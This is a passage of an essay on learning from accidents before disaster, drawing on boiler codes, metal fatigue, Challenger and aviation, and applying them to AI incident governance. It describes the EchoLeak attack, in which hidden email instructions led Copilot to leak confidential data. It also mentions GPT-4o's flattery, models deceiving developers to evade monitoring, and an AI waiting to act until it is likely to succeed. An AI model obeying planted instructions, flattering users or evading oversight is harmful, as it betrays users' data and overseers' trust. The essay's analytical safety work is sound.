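If an AI waits until it is likely to succeed, people will have few accidents to learn from. Some researchers think people could manage without them, because experiments, near misses and independent investigations also reveal how things fail. Others object to the comparison with boilers and metal because they think many disasters have no single mechanism, so an investigator who looks for the equivalent of a fatigue crack will not find one.

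### Learning before anyone is hurt

In 2025, security researchers made Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant with access to its users' email, leak confidential data. An attacker only had to send an email containing hidden instructions, and the victim did not have to click on anything. The researchers reported the flaw, which they called EchoLeak, and Microsoft fixed it.

Nobody had to wait for a disaster, but outsiders still don't know exactly why the attack worked. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that Copilot may have misidentified the hidden text as a request from its user, or it may have correctly identified the text as someone else's and followed it anyway. Those explanations require different repairs. To choose between them, an investigator would need a log of what Copilot read and did, its written reasoning, and a record of changes to its defences.

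The investigator might also need to rerun the incident with the same version of the model and the same settings, so companies would have to preserve old versions and let outsiders use them. They would also have to keep their logs long enough for an investigation. When the paper appeared, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. It had agreements with some approved customers to store nothing.

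In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) recommend an AI counterpart to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates aviation accidents independently of both the airlines and their regulator and publishes its findings in full. They also want anonymous, no-fault reporting, and want companies to imagine before each release that the system has failed and write down the decisions that could have led to the failure.

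The law supports only part of this programme. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, the European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents only after harm has occurred. California's SB 53 goes a little further by also requiring developers to report when a model deceives them to get round their monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided this happens outside a test and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe.

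### Knowing what to look for

In all of these methods, people choose what to record and test according to what they already believe. On 28 April 1988, part of the roof tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet. A flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the plane and everyone else survived. The sociologist John Downer (2010) uses the accident in *Anatomy of a Disaster* to show how careful tests can mislead.

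Boeing had pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number it planned for in an aircraft's life, and no major cracks appeared. It had also driven 15-inch blades through a pressurised section, because its engineers believed a broken engine blade would make the largest hole the skin would ever have. The skin opened in a small flap, as they had intended. But the fuselage in the pressure test was new, dry and properly bonded. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old and flew in warm, salty air, and salt water had seeped between badly bonded sheets of its skin. Tiny cracks along a row of rivets suddenly joined into one longer than the 40 inches the design allowed for.

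Downer calls this an *epistemic accident*, one caused by engineers holding a belief that was reasonable at the time but wrong. It is debatable how reasonable this belief was. The official investigators criticised the airline's maintenance, and engineers already knew that poor bonding made some early 737s crack, though they were surprised by how fast separate cracks could join up. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) go further, arguing that people knew about the danger before disasters such as Bhopal and Challenger and failed to act on it.

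Investigators of AI know less than Boeing did about which conditions matter. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that many of the most serious failures look like ordinary work. For example, people who get a long run of good answers from a system may gradually stop checking it, and serious errors may be too rare to make them careful again. An investigator could read every transcript from that period and find nothing wrong, because the change was in the users. The paper doesn't estimate how common this is. But one analysis of cloud services that run generative AI found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents, even though operators watch these services constantly for faults.

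An accident can therefore lead people to ask a question they hadn't thought of, which a planned experiment usually can't. The accident need not be a catastrophe. The Aloha accident killed one person, and because the aircraft landed, investigators could see exactly where it had torn. People can learn without disasters if they don't come to see small surprises as normal.

### Accidents without a broken part

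Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, gave the best-known argument that some accidents have no mechanism worth finding. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he described two properties of dangerous systems. The first, interactive complexity, means that parts affect each other in ways that operators neither expect nor see. The second, tight coupling, means that one event leads to the next too quickly and automatically for anyone to step in. An assembly line is tightly coupled but simple, since one stoppage halts everything and anyone can see why. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since trouble in the sociology department rarely spreads to physics. Perrow thought that nuclear plants and large aircraft had both properties.

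Suppose a plant has 1,000 parts. There are about 166 million ways to choose three of them. If each set of three has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of failing together in a way that wrecks the plant, the owner should expect a wreck about once every six years, even though no engineer would worry about any one of those combinations. Perrow's main example was the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, in which several minor faults in valves and warning lights coincided.

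Downer concludes that such accidents teach engineers very little, because the same combination will probably never recur and everyone already knows that valves stick. That is a little too pessimistic. People who cannot predict the combination can still loosen the coupling, for example by making an AI agent wait for a person's approval before it deletes anything. Perrow himself did not think most disasters were of this kind, and he excluded Challenger, Bhopal and Chernobyl.

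Nancy Leveson, an aerospace engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also studies accidents in which every part works, but she treats them as failures of control. In her account, designers, managers, operators and regulators must together keep a system within safe limits, and an accident happens when they fail. An investigator asks what the limits were, who was supposed to enforce them, and why those people thought at the time that their actions were adequate. Leveson argues in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* that engineers learn more from these questions than from assigning blame.

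Kroll and colleagues apply her approach to AI. They argue that developers too often treat a model's test scores, such as the AUC ("area under the curve") in their title, as evidence that the whole system is safe. One of their examples is a model that American healthcare providers used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers used the cost of a patient's past treatment as a measure of how ill the patient was. But less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with equivalent conditions. The model therefore underestimated how much care Black patients needed, and would have done so even if it had predicted costs more accurately.

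The error had a mechanism, although no component had failed. Anyone who knows about the difference in spending can predict the error, reproduce it with patient records and require developers to check for it. That is enough to call the mechanism characterised, even though it lies in the relation between the model and the health system around it.

Kroll and colleagues also reject the study of risks from hypothetical future AI as a distraction from real systems. Their rejection does not follow from Leveson's approach, in which engineers decide which losses to prevent before any have occurred.

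### Dangers that people get used to

On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, in January 1986, engineers from Morton Thiokol warned NASA that the rubber seals in the booster rockets might fail in the cold. Managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan later studied how competent people had come to approve the launch. Engineers had seen damage to the seals after earlier flights. Each time the shuttle came back safely, the damage seemed more acceptable, until anyone who wanted a delay had to prove that the launch was unsafe. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*. On her account, it could happen without anyone breaking a rule or knowingly risking lives. The case also shows that finding a mechanism is not enough, since the Thiokol engineers understood the effect of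 cold on the seals well enough to object.

Barkett and colleagues think AI companies are drifting in the same way. The companies compete with each other and, indirectly, with China. They treat each uneventful release as evidence that the next will be safe. Their safety researchers' concerns may never reach the people who decide on releases, and the companies write and enforce the policies meant to restrain them. Barkett and colleagues propose that a company should have to show that a system is safe before each new stage of release, and that the people who can stop a release should not answer to those who want to ship it.

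Barkett and colleagues admit that their evidence is consistent with drift but does not prove it. Researchers have left AI companies in protest and the companies have revised their safety policies, but both could also happen at organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. They suggest that policy changes should mostly follow new safety findings if companies are learning, and mostly follow competitors' moves if standards are slipping. Anyone could check this against the published versions of the policies. OpenAI's decision to pause access to its long-running model after staff saw unwanted behaviour looks like learning, but a single decision is weak evidence about the trend.

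### Why other industries can't borrow the airliner's record

People often cite airliners as proof that engineers can make a complicated machine extremely safe. Downer's *The Aviation Paradox* (2017) argues that the usual explanation, rigorous testing, cannot be right. American regulators expect a critical system to run for an average of more than a billion hours between failures. A single test unit would have to run for over 114,000 years to show this. Engineers therefore rely partly on calculation. They add backup parts and multiply together each part's probability of failure, as in the example of the three AI monitors. Here too, the result holds only if the failures are independent, and they are not when a flock of birds hits two engines at once.

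Yet airliners are about as reliable as the calculations predict. Downer attributes this to manufacturers changing their designs very slowly and studying every failure closely. They put composite materials and electronic flight controls into airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades. Each new airliner therefore closely resembles thousands of older ones, so engineers can predict its reliability from theirs, and the lessons of a crash still apply to the next model.

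Downer's counterexample is Concorde, which had new wings, new alloys and a new cruising height. Only 14 entered service. They made about 50,000 flights and had one fatal crash, from which Downer concludes that Concorde was about ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners. One crash is weak evidence for that, since an aircraft ten times as safe would still have had roughly a one-in-ten chance of crashing in so few flights. But Concorde never flew enough for anyone to know how safe it was, which supports his larger point.

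Smaller changes can also make the record of earlier aircraft a poor guide to a new one. Boeing told regulators that a new automatic system on the 737 MAX had already worked well on a military tanker, but the airliner's version differed in important ways, and two 737 MAXs crashed, in 2018 and 2019. Regulators can demand more scrutiny for new designs than for light modifications, but Downer notes in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that they can never define a light modification exactly.

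Downer's *Rational Accidents* (2024) applies the argument to reactors, deep-sea drilling platforms and systems of nuclear deterrence. When a technology lacks a long record of similar designs in service, engineers have to build one almost from the beginning. In aviation, building that record involved accidents that killed thousands of people.

This account only partly fits AI. Copies of one model can do a great deal of work in a few months, so experience builds up much faster than it did with aircraft. But developers also replace their models quickly, and small changes can have large effects. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company later said that several changes that had each looked beneficial might have combined to cause this. Christiano's argument that each model is a small step from the last therefore has to hold for behaviour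 as well as ability.

### When to look for a mechanism

Metal fatigue and boiler explosions are good evidence that searching for mechanisms can work even when organisations are also at fault. Many boilers that burst had careless owners, and many had never been examined by a competent inspector. But the same few physical processes recurred under very different owners, and engineers could reproduce them and write rules to prevent them.

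If the same failure occurs in different machines under different managers, investigators should therefore look for a process in the material or the design. Perrow's argument fits best when familiar faults combine in a new way, and Leveson's when each part works but people have connected or supervised the parts badly. Vaughan explains why people carry on after they have noticed a danger.

Most accidents need more than one explanation. The cracks explain why Aloha's roof tore, and gaps in inspection and in engineers' beliefs explain why the aircraft was still flying. The psychologist James Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, described disasters as having many causes, "each one necessary but singly insufficient". Having many causes is sometimes a reason to look beyond the mechanism, but it is also a reason to study it, because if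 every cause was necessary, removing any one would have prevented the disaster, and cracks are often easier to remove than commercial incentives.

Today's AI failures include both kinds. Attacks like EchoLeak work against many different products, which suggests a common mechanism. Kasneci and Kasneci say these attacks work because many AI systems do not reliably separate the material they read from the instructions they should follow, and they recommend enforcing that separation with software outside the model. GPT-4o's flattery looks more like one of Perrow's unexpected combinations. But OpenAI could investigate it in a way that was impossible after Three Mile Island, by retraining the model with one change left out at a time and seeing when the flattery disappears.

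## Boiler explosions: how long it took and what delayed the codes

High-pressure steam engines appeared soon after 1800, but the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) did not publish its first boiler code until 1915. Anyone who hopes to make AI safe through experience needs to know why this took more than a century. If engineers spent that time working out why boilers burst, faster research might shorten the process for AI, since a developer can retrain and retest a model far more quickly than an engineer can wear out a boiler. Faster research would help much less if engineers knew enough early on but owners and legislators would not act.

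### How a boiler bursts

Imagine slicing a cylindrical boiler in half along its length. Steam at pressure *p* pushes the halves apart with a force of 2*prL*, where *r* is the radius and *L* the length. Two strips of plate, each of thickness *t*, have to hold the halves together, so the stress in the plate, which engineers call hoop stress, is

σ = 2prL / 2tL = pr / t

Suppose the radius is 600 mm, the plate is 10 mm thick and the steam is at 0.7 megapascals (MPa), about 100 pounds per square inch (psi). The stress is 0.7 × 600 / 10, or 42 MPa. If corrosion thins the plate to 5 mm, the stress doubles to 84 MPa. The steam also pushes on the ends of the boiler, but the resulting stress along its length is only half as large. The seams that run lengthways are therefore the main concern.

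Nineteenth-century boilermakers closed these seams with rivets, and every rivet hole removed metal. If the holes are 25 mm wide and their centres are 80 mm apart, about 69% of the metal remains. The strength of a joint as a fraction of the strength of the whole plate is its *joint efficiency*, E. Engineers also divide by a *safety factor*, F, to allow for poor steel, wear and mistakes. If the steel breaks at a stress S, the highest permissible pressure is

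p = S × t × E / (F × r)

If the example boiler's steel breaks at 400 MPa, its joint efficiency is 0.7 and the safety factor is 5, it may work at up to 0.93 MPa, so a pressure of 0.7 MPa is acceptable. When only 5 mm of plate is left, the limit falls to 0.47 MPa, and the owner has to lower the pressure or replace the boiler. An inspector can apply this rule without a theory of how metal breaks.

Each main cause of explosions changes one term in the equation. A jammed or overloaded safety valve lets *p* rise. Corrosion reduces *t*. When the water runs low, the fire heats the exposed plate, which weakens the metal and lowers *S*. A crack at a seam reduces *t* where the rivet holes have already weakened the plate.

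*Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (Marten, 1872) lists 1,046 explosions, which killed 4,076 people. Marten, the chief engineer of a British inspection and insurance company, could assign a cause to 649 of the explosions: 145 to corrosion and wear, 137 to excess pressure, 125 to faulty construction or late repairs, 119 to the collapse of internal tubes, 114 mostly to low water or scale, and 9 to outside causes such as lightning. He admitted that many of these findings were no doubt wrong.

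He also explained why a single split could wreck a building. The water in a boiler is far hotter than its normal boiling point, and only the pressure keeps it liquid. In the example boiler, the water would be at about 170°C, and roughly an eighth of it would flash into steam once the shell opened.

### High pressure and early theories

James Watt's engines used steam at 5 to 15 psi. Watt thought higher pressures too dangerous and opposed them, but his patent expired in 1800, and Richard Trevithick in England and Oliver Evans in the United States soon designed high-pressure engines. Leveson (1992), in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, treats the explosions that followed as a warning to programmers. (IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021) reprints the paper in full.)

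A boiler blew up at Greenwich in September 1803. According to a history quoted in *Why programs fail and get hacked* (2005), the boy who had learned to run the engine had gone off to catch eels, and a labourer stopped it without releasing the safety valve. A worse explosion in London in 1815 destroyed a cast-iron boiler that was too thin on one side. It led to a parliamentary committee, which in 1817 recommended wrought iron, inspections, and two safety valves on every boiler. Marten reports that each valve was to open at a third of the pressure the boiler had withstood in a test. That amounts to a safety factor of at least three, almost a century before ASME's code. Parliament did not put the recommendations into effect.

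Public alarm made manufacturers add safety valves and lead plugs meant to melt if the boiler overheated, but explosions kept increasing. According to Leveson, this was because engineers did not fully understand what went on inside a boiler and had designed the devices for careful, competent operators. But operators had little training, and their employers could get more work out of an engine by overriding its safety devices. Bartrip recounts in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* that some put bricks on the valves. One factory inspector knew of a twelve-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers.

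People also had trouble believing that ordinary steam pressure could do so much damage. Some thought the steam broke down into gases that exploded. Others thought that undisturbed steam grew much hotter than the water beneath it, and that opening a valve mixed the two and caused a sudden burst of pressure. A jury in Leicester accepted the gas theory as late as 1866, although the boiler had failed because its access hole weakened the shell. In 1872 a trade magazine was still refuting a theory of "explosive electricity", according to the Heating Museum page *Boiler Explosions*. People who blamed chemistry or electricity had little reason to measure the boiler plate.

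### Steamboats and federal research

In 1824 the US House of Representatives discussed banning high-pressure steamboat engines. According to *The Future Of An Explosion* in Invention & Technology, members had little time left in the session and almost no information about engines or boilers, and the resolution died. This is fairly direct evidence that ignorance delayed the law.

Craftsmen and inventors in Philadelphia founded the Franklin Institute the same year, and it later spent six years studying boiler explosions. The federal government paid for the apparatus, its first grant for technological research. The Institute published the first report of its experiments for the Treasury in 1836. Its researchers disproved popular theories, gave guidelines for building boilers, and urged Congress to regulate boilers and the engineers who ran them.

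Operators judged the water level by opening small taps, called gauge cocks, at different heights on the boiler. The researchers found that the taps did not show the true level and that a glass tube was much more reliable if kept clean, according to a passage by the historian John Burke in the seafarers' forum thread *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*. The likely reason, according to a contributor to the thread, is that water under high pressure flashes into steam as it leaves the tap, and only an experienced operator can tell the difference.

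By the late 1830s Congress had much of the information it had lacked in 1824. But its first steamboat act, in 1838, focused on the criminal negligence of captains and operators, and it did little good, according to the forum post *Steamboat Act of 1838 and 1852*. Senator Thomas Hart Benton, who helped defeat one safety bill, said that he had never met with an accident on a steamboat and always asked on boarding whether the machinery was in good order. The Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848.

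Congress passed the second act in 1852. It provided for inspectors of hulls and boilers and barred officials from licensing passenger steamboats that did not comply. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, a statistical study of explosions, deaths and traffic, found that this act sharply reduced explosions at first, while the 1838 act did not. But it also found that boilers had been getting steadily safer per person-mile from the beginning, and suggests that federal research may have done more good than regulation. The new inspection service made mistakes. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, describes the controversy over a patented safety guard that the Treasury introduced.

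Congress did not extend the rules to locomotives or factories. Their owners could read the same reports, but according to Leveson, explosions continued. This suggests that knowledge alone was not enough to prevent them, although the number of factory boilers was also growing fast.

### Inspection without compulsion in Britain

Britain had less excuse for ignorance by mid-century, but recorded deaths from land boilers rose from 209 in the 1840s to 486 in the 1850s and 710 in the 1860s, though the early counts are almost certainly too low. Bartrip explains that explosions could be investigated only through a coroner's inquest, held only when someone died. Jurors knew little about boilers, many witnesses knew even less, and the verdict was almost always accidental death. In the 1860s the Home Office and the Board of Trade each argued that boiler explosions were the other's responsibility.

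The engineer William Fairbairn set up an association in Manchester in 1855 to inspect its members' boilers. He wanted to prevent explosions and to remove "any pretence for Government inspection". He invited 635 steam users, and 271 joined. Insurance companies soon offered inspections as well. Inspected boilers had a good record, but their owners were probably the more careful ones. In 1870, fewer than 20,000 of an estimated 100,000 to 200,000 boilers were independently inspected. The inspectors had no power to shut a boiler down. One company chairman knew of defective boilers that stayed in use after his company refused to insure them, sometimes with disastrous results.

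Bills for compulsory inspection failed in 1869 and 1870, and Bartrip thinks pressure from the private inspection bodies probably defeated the first. A parliamentary committee then considered the question. Its chairman also sat on the committee of the Manchester association. The parliamentary committee decided that explosions were too rare to justify compulsory inspection, and that compulsion might make owners feel less responsible for safety.

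Owners had little incentive to hurry. Britain recorded 483 explosions in the 1860s, or about 48 a year, among 100,000 to 200,000 working boilers. At that rate, a given boiler would explode roughly once in 2,000 to 4,000 years, whereas every thorough inspection meant stopping production. One boilermaker told the committee that "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt by the explosion", and injured workers seldom won damages.

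The UK's *Boiler Explosions Act 1882* was what we would now call an incident-reporting law. It required owners to report an explosion within 24 hours. The Board of Trade could send independent engineers to find the cause, and it had to publish their reports. The act contained no design rules and did not require anyone to inspect a boiler before it exploded.

Deaths had already fallen by then, from an average of 71 a year in the 1860s to 37 in 1882. Boilermakers had begun to replace wrought iron with mild steel, which is stronger, and to drill rivet holes and close rivets by machine. Bartrip thinks that private inspection, more careful managers and workers, better medical care and an 1880 law on employers' liability may also have helped, but he cannot say how much each contributed.

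### The Grover explosion and the American code

Steam pressures in American factories kept rising. A typical engine ran at 30 psi in 1850 and 80 psi in 1890, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*. Boilers continued to explode even though the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company had combined inspection with insurance since 1866. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* quotes the company's records for 1880, which list 170 explosions and 259 deaths. ASME counts 159 explosions that year and more than 2,000 in the society's first decade, with about 100,000 boilers in service in 1890. That is at least one boiler in 500 each year, several times the British rate in the 1860s, though the two countries may have counted differently.

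In November 1897 a boiler exploded at an elevator works in Rochester, New York. The boiler was only four years old and well maintained. The explosion killed the fireman and Patrick Shields, a Hartford inspector who had walked in less than five minutes earlier. In a letter that American Machinist printed that year, Hartford's president blamed a hidden crack where one plate overlapped another.

The magazine also reprinted an explanation of how such cracks formed. Boilermakers curved their plates between rollers, but the last five or six inches of each plate slipped off the rollers and stayed nearly straight. Workers then hammered this edge down cold to meet the plate beneath. The hammering could start small cracks, which grew deeper as the boiler flexed under changing pressure, a form of metal fatigue. One boiler that was cut up had been in service with only "the merest skin of metal" holding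 parts of the seam together. The remedy was to bend both ends of the plate to the right curve before rolling it. Hartford had sent printed warnings to boilermakers all over the country.

Just before eight in the morning on 20 March 1905, a boiler with this kind of seam exploded at R. B. Grover & Company's shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. Half the people in the building were in the part that collapsed, and fire reached many of them before rescuers could. *The True Harnessing of Steam* and a second history by ASME date the explosion to 10 March. But The Locomotive's *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), which Hartford published the following month, says that workers lit the boiler on Sunday 19 March and it exploded on the Monday. In 1905, 20 March was a Monday and 10 March was a Friday, so ASME's date must be a mistake.

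All the accounts give 58 deaths. *The Locomotive* reports 117 other people injured in the collapsed part of the factory, while the City of Brockton's *The Grover Disaster* (2018) gives 150, which may include people injured elsewhere.

A Hartford inspector had examined the inside of the boiler on 28 December 1904 and found no defects. After the explosion, investigators found the fusible plug unmelted, which ruled out low water. The Locomotive blamed a crack in the overlapping seam and said no known method could have revealed it before it broke through the plate. Hartford had insured the boiler, so it had an interest in this conclusion. But two state inspectors and three insurance inspectors, who also had a professional interest in it, told the inquest the same thing. The district attorney put the moral responsibility on whoever had devised this type of boiler.

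The hoop stress formula shows how such a crack could go undetected. In the example boiler, whose steel breaks at 400 MPa, the average stress in the remaining metal reaches the breaking point only when about 1 mm of the 10 mm plate is left. A water test at one and a half times the working pressure would burst the plate only if less than about 1.6 mm were left, so the boiler could pass its test and be close to bursting a few months later. Real plate would break with somewhat more metal left, because stress concentrates at the tip of a crack.

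The smallest crack an inspector could reliably find (*d* in the rule d + g < c) had already gone right through the plate, but a shallower crack (*c*) could burst the boiler. Since *d* was larger than *c*, more frequent inspections could not have solved the problem, and engineers had to change the seam or the way boilermakers made it.

Another boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Lynn, Massachusetts, in December 1906. The following year, the state's legislators considered *An Act To Provide For Better Protection Of Stationary Boilers Against Explosion* (Massachusetts Senate, 1907). A five-member Board of Boiler Rules published its requirements in 1908, and the state enacted them. Thomson calls them the strictest boiler inspection laws the country had yet seen. In 1911, ASME formed a committee to write a code that other states could adopt. The 1914 edition, published in 1915, had 114 small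 pages and defined the maximum allowable working pressure, the minimum distance between rows of rivets and the minimum capacity of safety valves.

Some manufacturers opposed limits on pressure, and railway managers wanted different rules for locomotives. John C. Parker, an engineer involved in making boilers in Philadelphia, accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company. ASME's code became binding only where legislators adopted it, as most American states and Canadian provinces later did.

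The overlap may not have caused the cracks. In a forum comment below a transcript of The Locomotive's article, steam enthusiast Jim Templin argues that the cracks came from punching the rivet holes, which hardens the surrounding metal, and that British builders went on making overlapping seams safely. By his account, the American rules required new boilers to have butt joints, in which the plates meet edge to edge under a covering strap, and makers of butt joints no longer used plain punched holes. He cites research suggesting that ASME knew early on that punching was to blame, but inspectors had no uniform records of how a boilermaker had made the holes. If he is right, ASME regulated the type of joint, which inspectors could check, instead of the punching that caused the cracks.

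### What people knew before anyone enforced it

Leveson argued in 1992 that software engineers resembled early boilermakers because they invented new tools faster than they tested whether the tools worked, and lacked a scientific understanding of why their products failed. That description fits boilermaking in the years before the Franklin Institute's reports well, but it fits the later delays less well. Corrosion and wear, excess pressure, and low water or scale together accounted for 396 of the 649 explosions that Marten could explain. The committee of 1817 had already recommended inspections and a limit on pressure, but American steamboats didn't get effective inspection until 35 years after that, and Massachusetts didn't adopt its strict rules for factory boilers until 1908, 91 years after the committee.

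Ignorance mattered more with hidden seam cracks, because inspectors could not find them. Even so, Hartford had published a mechanism and a remedy more than seven years before the Grover explosion and about ten years before the Massachusetts rules. The Grover boiler was built in 1891, so advice to boilermakers in 1897 could not have saved it. Preventing the explosion would have required telling owners to stop using boilers that inspectors had just passed.

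Leveson also compares deaths from boiler explosions in 1905: 14 in Britain and 383 in the United States. The United States had about twice as many people, and the Grover explosion presumably accounts for 58 of its deaths, but the gap is still very large. She attributes it to the high standards that Britain enforced late in the nineteenth century. Those standards are probably not the full explanation, since by Bartrip's figures British deaths had already fallen to 33 by 1885, when Parliament still did not require owners to have factory boilers inspected. Insurers and better steel were probably responsible for much of the decline. Incentives therefore delayed the law in the 1860s and later encouraged some owners to look after their boilers without it.

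Rising pressure made all of this harder. For the same radius and plate thickness, going from 30 to 80 psi multiplies the hoop stress by about 2.7. The formula still holds at the higher pressure, but a long record of safe running at 30 psi is little evidence that a boiler is safe at 80. This supports Leveson's demand for tested theory and counts against relying on experience alone with AI systems whose abilities keep growing. Her comparison is limited, though, because engineers have no equivalent of plate thickness to measure in a program.

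Leveson thought Watt's campaign against high pressure had only delayed its use somewhat in Britain. She preferred the example of the electrical inventor Elihu Thomson, who in the 1880s promoted safety devices for high-voltage current instead of opposing it. The history of boilers only partly supports her preference. Explosions kept increasing for decades after manufacturers introduced safety devices such as safety valves and fusible plugs. The butt joint did more against hidden cracks, because it did not rely on operators to leave valves alone or on inspectors to find cracks that the plates concealed.

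## From the Versailles rail accident of 1842 to the crack-growth law of the 1960s

The hidden cracks in boiler seams were a form of metal fatigue, which engineers understood much less well than corrosion or excess pressure. Fatigue had been breaking railway axles since the 1840s. The history of fatigue is a better test than the history of boilers of whether accidents reveal mechanisms. Some people expect investigators to learn from a serious failure how it happened, while others think investigators learn only that they lack an explanation and must look for one elsewhere.

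### The Versailles axle and Rankine's fissure

On Sunday 8 May 1842, a train left Versailles for Paris with about 770 people on board, many of them returning from celebrations for the king. The train was travelling at about 40 km/h when an axle on the leading locomotive snapped. The second locomotive and the carriages ran into the wreck and caught fire from its scattered coals. The railway had locked the passengers in the carriages, as was usual in continental Europe. Estimates of the death toll range from 52 to 200 because the bodies were too badly burned to count.

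French railways stopped locking passengers in, which made derailments less deadly but didn't prevent them. A government commission also recommended testing axles to find out how long they lasted, and replacing each one after a safe distance. Coach operators had similar rules, such as one requiring new axles on mail coaches after 60,000 km (Schütz, 1996, *A History of Fatigue*). Engineers can write such a rule from a count of breakages without knowing why axles break, but the count is a poor guide once the axles or the loads change.

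In 1837, five years before the Versailles accident, a German mining official named Albert published the first known fatigue tests, on the conveyor chains that kept failing in the mines at Clausthal. He then solved the problem by inventing wire rope, but he did not explain why the chains had failed.

Ten months after the Versailles accident, Rankine offered a much better explanation in *On the causes of the unexpected breakage of the Journals*, a paper he gave to the Institution of Civil Engineers. He described five axles from a large collection that had broken after two to four years of use. All five had broken at the sharp corner where the journal, the narrow part that turns in the bearing, met the thicker body of the axle. A smooth fissure, on average half an inch deep, ran around each axle at this corner. Rankine concluded that the fissure had crept inwards from the surface until the sound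 iron left in the middle was too thin to withstand a shock.

Most engineers believed that iron started out fibrous and gradually became crystalline and brittle in service. Rankine replied that the iron in all five axles was still fibrous, and that when a broken axle did look crystalline, it was hard to prove that the iron at that spot had not been crystalline from the start.

Rankine proposed forging a large curve at the shoulder instead of a sharp corner. To test this, he had several axles made with a curved shoulder at one end and a sharp one at the other, and broke them with a hammer. The sharp-cornered ends broke at the first blow, while the curved ends withstood five to eight blows. The remedy was right, but the test was weaker evidence than it seems, because a hammer breaks an axle by impact and the axles he was studying had failed through slow cracking. His theory also assumed that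 iron fibres lost their elasticity where they entered the body of the axle, which is not how engineers now explain stress concentration.

### Sixty years of crystallisation

Iron and steel are crystalline from the start. A slowly growing crack leaves a fairly smooth surface, but when the remaining metal gives way suddenly, the break often exposes bright grains. Someone who saw those grains in an axle that had once been tough could reasonably think that the metal had changed.

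Petroski (2007), in *Why Things Break*, says this remained the conventional explanation for the rest of the century. In 1847 a cast-iron railway bridge over the River Dee at Chester broke under a train, killing five people. Its designer, Robert Stephenson, blamed a derailment, but eyewitnesses contradicted him, and the inquest jury said the girder had been too weak for fast trains. A royal commission then loaded iron girders repeatedly and confirmed that this weakened them. In its 1849 report, however, the commission still interpreted the broken surfaces as the old theory suggested, describing "a peculiar crystalline fracture" in the beams.

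Kiel University's claim that engineers simply ignored Rankine's papers is a little too strong, since designers did learn to avoid sharp corners, and in 1854 he took part in the discussion of another paper on fatigue and found his ideas confirmed there. But according to James (2014), the crystallisation theory was not finally rejected until 1903, when researchers used microscopes to watch cracks start and grow from fine bands of slipping metal.

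Engineers had many failures to learn from. By 1854 one member of the Institution of Mechanical Engineers had seen a collection of hundreds, perhaps thousands, of broken axles. According to Schütz, English newspapers were still reporting the "most serious railway accident of the week" in 1887, and fatigue was often the cause. But more broken axles would have done little to settle the argument, because under either theory axles break after long service. The theories differed on whether a worn axle that had not yet broken would have a crack at the shoulder or iron that had changed its structure. To find out which was right, somebody had to cut up axles that looked sound, or watch metal under a microscope.

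### Wöhler's machines

August Wöhler, who was in charge of rolling stock at a Prussian railway, complained in 1870 that people had blamed broken axles on crystallisation, the earth's magnetism and "other dark notions" before they accepted that the axles were too weak. He had begun in the late 1850s by measuring what an axle had to withstand. He fitted carriages with levers that scratched the bending of the axle onto a zinc plate, and collected measurements over 22,000 km of travel. He then bent the axle with a known force to find the load each scratch represented. The largest load on a trip was about a third higher than the load on a stationary axle.

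Wöhler reasoned that an axle met its largest load less than once a mile, and that wear at the bearings would end its service life after 200,000 miles. An axle that could survive 200,000 of the largest bends would therefore be safe. He had no test data yet, so he had to estimate the load an axle could withstand that many times.

To get the data, he built a machine that turned a loaded axle. Mines Albi, a French engineering school, describes this as a reasonable imitation of an axle in service. Every turn stretches and then squeezes each point on the surface, as happens under a moving train. The machine ran very slowly, so he designed others that could also pull, bend and twist smaller specimens, some of them notched.

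Wöhler published his conclusions in 1870. He found that fatigue depends mainly on the range between the highest and lowest stress in each cycle, although a high maximum makes a given range more damaging. He recommended a safety factor of two for static strength and another of two for fatigue. He excluded joints and notched parts from this rule because, he said, they needed separate tests.

Engineers now present results like his as an *S–N curve*, with stress on one axis and the number of cycles to failure on the other. Each point requires breaking a specimen. Designers use the curve to look up how long a part will last at a given stress, or the highest stress it can bear for a given life. Many steels have an endurance limit, a stress below which they seem to last indefinitely, but aluminium does not. Wöhler published his results as tables, and his successor in Berlin drew the curves. In 1910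 the American Basquin found that much of the curve is a straight line on logarithmic scales, which makes it a power law like the one for the paper clips. He relied mostly on Wöhler's tests, which were then about fifty years old.

By 1870 Wöhler had largely characterised metal fatigue, though many engineers still held a false theory of what it was. His success also depended on people accepting his rules. In 1876 he proposed official strength requirements for iron and steel, and in 1881 the German and Austrian steelmakers protested violently against them.

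Suo (2014) warns in *Fatigue*, a set of Harvard lecture notes, that the curve can be dangerous to use without knowing what flaws a part contains. Wöhler had seen hardly visible cracks in cast-steel axles grow 20 mm inwards over several years, but his tables could not be used to work out how much longer such an axle would last.

### Energy and intensity

Griffith's work on cracks began with fatigue. He wanted to know how filing, grinding or polishing the surface affected machine parts under repeated loads. In 1913 another British researcher, Inglis, had calculated the stress at the end of an elliptical hole in a plate as roughly

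σmax = 2σ√(a/ρ)

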